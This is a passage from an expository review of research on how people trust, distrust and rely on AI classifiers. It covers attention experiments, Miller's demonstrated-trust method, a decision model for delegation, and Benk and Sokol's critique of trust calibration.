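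*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) recommends "healthy distrust", which means being critical of a system's outputs without refusing to use the system. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that people can have good reason to distrust even a system that meets every standard of trustworthiness, if relying on it conflicts with their autonomy or legitimate interests. A person might accept that a police classifier is accurate and still object to what the police use it for. Measuring accuracy cannot show that this distrust is mistaken, so it falls outside both kinds of calibration.

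Telling people to distrust a classifier does not guarantee healthy distrust. In Peters and Scharlau's study, sceptical instructions did not make people better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

### Attention to wrong labels

In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (January 2026), Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau looked for a sign of distrust that depends on neither ratings nor decisions. They reasoned that a wrong label might make people wary, perhaps without their noticing, and that wary people would give the picture more attention.

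They measured how fast people processed two shapes, rather than where people looked. The shapes appeared on either side of a central mark, and each flickered briefly, either at the same moment or up to a tenth of a second apart. People then said which had flickered first. People tend to notice a change sooner in something they are attending to, so their mistakes about the order show how they divided their attention.

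The calculation comes from the Theory of Visual Attention, which describes attention with two numbers. The capacity C is the total processing speed, in items per second, and the weight w is the share of it that one shape receives. If that shape flickers t seconds before the other:

chance of saying that it flickered first = 1 − (1 − w) × e^(−C × w × t)

When the two flicker together, t is zero and the chance is w. With a capacity of 106 and equal weights, a person would get the order right about 79 percent of the time when the flickers are one sixtieth of a second apart.

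In the first experiment, 32 students sorted shapes into two types by rules they had learned. The blue shapes were easier to sort than the red ones. The second experiment had 49 students after exclusions. In it, the central mark was also a label, "A" or "B", that an AI had supposedly given to both shapes. The label was right for both shapes, one or neither. After each flicker question, participants judged whether the label was right for each shape. In some trials, they could postpone the decision.

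| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Shapes that are hard to sort get more attention | The reverse: a hard red shape got 45% when paired with an easy blue one |
| Total capacity differs between right and wrong labels | Weak support: 112 items per second when both labels were right, 106 when both were wrong |
| A wrongly labelled shape gets more attention than a rightly labelled one | Failed: each got 50% |
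| The option to decide later improves judgement | Untested: only 12 people ever used it |

The third hypothesis most directly tested whether wrong labels attract attention, and it clearly failed, with a plausible range of 49 to 51 percent. But participants knew they would have to judge both shapes, so they had good reason to attend to both equally. The result therefore doesn't show that they failed to notice the errors.

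The difference in capacity was small and uncertain. By the formula, it would raise the share of correct answers at a gap of one sixtieth of a second from about 79 to 80 percent. It also had no meaningful relationship with how well people judged the labels. The blue shapes stood out slightly more from the grey background, which could explain the first result more simply than difficulty does.

Peters and colleagues conclude that neither number clearly indicates healthy distrust. They can't say whether attention matched the trust or distrust people felt, because they left participants' ratings of both out of the analysis. The participants also knew that no real AI had produced the labels, so they had less reason to feel either.

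### Whether reliance is observable trust

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, distinguishes "perceived trust", which people report, from "demonstrated trust", which they show by relying on a machine. People who are only asked for a rating risk nothing by giving a high one. Miller models demonstrated trust on the trust fall, in which a person falls backwards and counts on others to catch them. In the machine version, people get to know a system and then choose, without seeing its answer, whether to let it do a task or do it themselves.

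Miller counts reliance as a sign of trust only if the person has a choice and stands to lose something, even just a small bonus or points in a game. He also wants researchers to vary how good the machine is, because otherwise they can't tell whether more trust is an improvement. He recommends collecting ratings as well, since an explanation that made people rely on a system they felt uneasy about would be a poor result.

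Scharowski and colleagues take the opposing view in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022). They argue that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so each needs its own measure, and they state that studies of reliance alone don't measure trust. The argument is partly about definitions, but people can also rely on a machine without trusting it. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may have to use a system they don't trust highly.

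A simple model of the choice shows how the two come apart. Let p be the chance, in the person's opinion, that the classifier will be right, and q the chance that they would be right themselves. Let v be the value of a right answer and k the cost, in time and effort, of doing the task without the classifier. It then pays to leave the task to the classifier when:

p > q − k ÷ v

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and the effort of doing the task is equivalent to losing 3 points. Someone who expects to be right 90 percent of the time will hand the task to any classifier they think is more than 60 percent accurate. If the task takes no effort, the same person will hand it over only if they think the classifier is more than 90 percent accurate. Their behaviour could therefore change even if their opinion of the classifier doesn't. Time pressure can also make them more willing to hand over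 the task, by lowering how often they expect to be right themselves.

Whether people rely on a machine depends on how much they trust it compared with their own judgement. This explains why Yu and colleagues' participants, who couldn't see the drinking glasses they were judging, followed monitors of very different accuracy about equally often but gave them different trust ratings.

Studies of chatbots have also compared stated trust with behaviour. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, largely because social barriers made experts harder to approach. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people followed its advice. Its effect was modest,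 at 0.21 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.48 for people's prior opinions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-question trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system, which may differ from whether they actually do.

Miller's method can still work despite this objection if researchers vary only the classifier's record between two randomly assigned groups. When both groups have the same pictures, time limit and payment, a difference in reliance is good evidence of a difference in trust. The overall level of reliance in one group is much weaker evidence of trust.

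Prediction tasks largely avoid the problem. A person who says that a classifier will get a picture right saves no effort by saying so and isn't choosing between the classifier and themselves, so their answer is a much more direct measure of p. But these tasks often have no penalty for being wrong, and Kim and colleagues would call an expectation without such a risk "confidence" rather than trust. A small bonus for each correct prediction would add some of that risk.

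### An argument against calibrating trust at all

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question whether well-calibrated trust is the right goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified, but that is little evidence of whether the decision was good.

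Benk and Sokol's argument uses a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and they know the probabilities or could in principle find them out. In a "large-world" problem, some of the outcomes, or even the person's own goals, are unclear. They say that calibrating trust assumes there is a way to tell whether the AI's output is correct, a stable standard to judge it by, and a fixed decision to make. Large-world problems may lack all three. An AI can even change what its user wants, which changes the standard the user judges it by.

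Benk and Sokol also separate levels of decision. A hiker in fog has to choose a path, but also how to decide, for example by following a rule, waiting for the fog to clear or delegating to the tool. The highest level is deciding which goals matter. Questions about trust concern only whether to delegate, so a study limited to them could miss that the hiker should have been thinking about shelter. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people with the higher levels too. They use the term "bidirectional alignment" for the idea that people and AI should adapt to each other in this way.

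Benk and Sokol concede that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and sorting pictures into fixed categories is about as well defined as a task can be. Some labels are disputed, as in ImageNet, but researchers can correct them or leave out the doubtful pictures.

The hiker's case is also less damaging than it looks. Miller uses a definition from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, in which people trust a machine to do a particular thing in a particular context. By that definition, the hiker was right to trust the tool about distance. Taking its advice as a judgement about safety would have been misplaced trust, like relying on a plant identification app to say whether a berry is edible. But if the hiker never thought about safety, Benk and Sokol are right, because no adjustment of trust would have helped.

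Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that trust calibration only needs better mathematics, such as the framework of Guo and colleagues, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker. They answer that this framework works only when the problem is already fully defined, because someone has to state in advance what each outcome is worth. They are right, but many larger decisions contain a part that can be defined this way. A vet may not be able to say in advance what every outcome of treating a sick bird is worth, but still benefits from knowing how far to trust an app that identifies its species. Their criticism applies much more strongly when a user asks a vision-language model what to do about the bird.

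### Which claims need the word "trust"

Many findings about classifiers stand without any mention of trust. Researchers can calculate a switch rate, or the accuracy lost through poor reliance, without knowing what anyone believed. Other claims do depend on people's expectations:

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People adopted the classifier's label in most disagreements | Reliance | Their answers before and after seeing the label |
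| People accepted too many wrong labels | Reliance | The same, plus the correct labels |
| People expected the classifier to be right about this picture | Trust, if being wrong has a cost | Predictions or ratings made before the label appears |
| People followed the label because they expected it to be right | Trust and reliance | Both measures, with effort, time and self-confidence held steady |
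| People kept using the classifier after losing faith in it | Trust and reliance | Both measures, taken repeatedly |

Guo and colleagues point out that people may rely on an AI badly because they misjudge its accuracy, or because they know its accuracy but don't work out which recommendations to follow. A hospital that wants fewer missed tumours has to know which problem its radiologists have. Telling them the system's accuracy could correct the first, while the second may call for better incentives or a procedure that makes them think before accepting an answer. Either problem could produce the same record of accepted and rejected labels, so the hospital would also have to find out how accurate its radiologists thought the system was.
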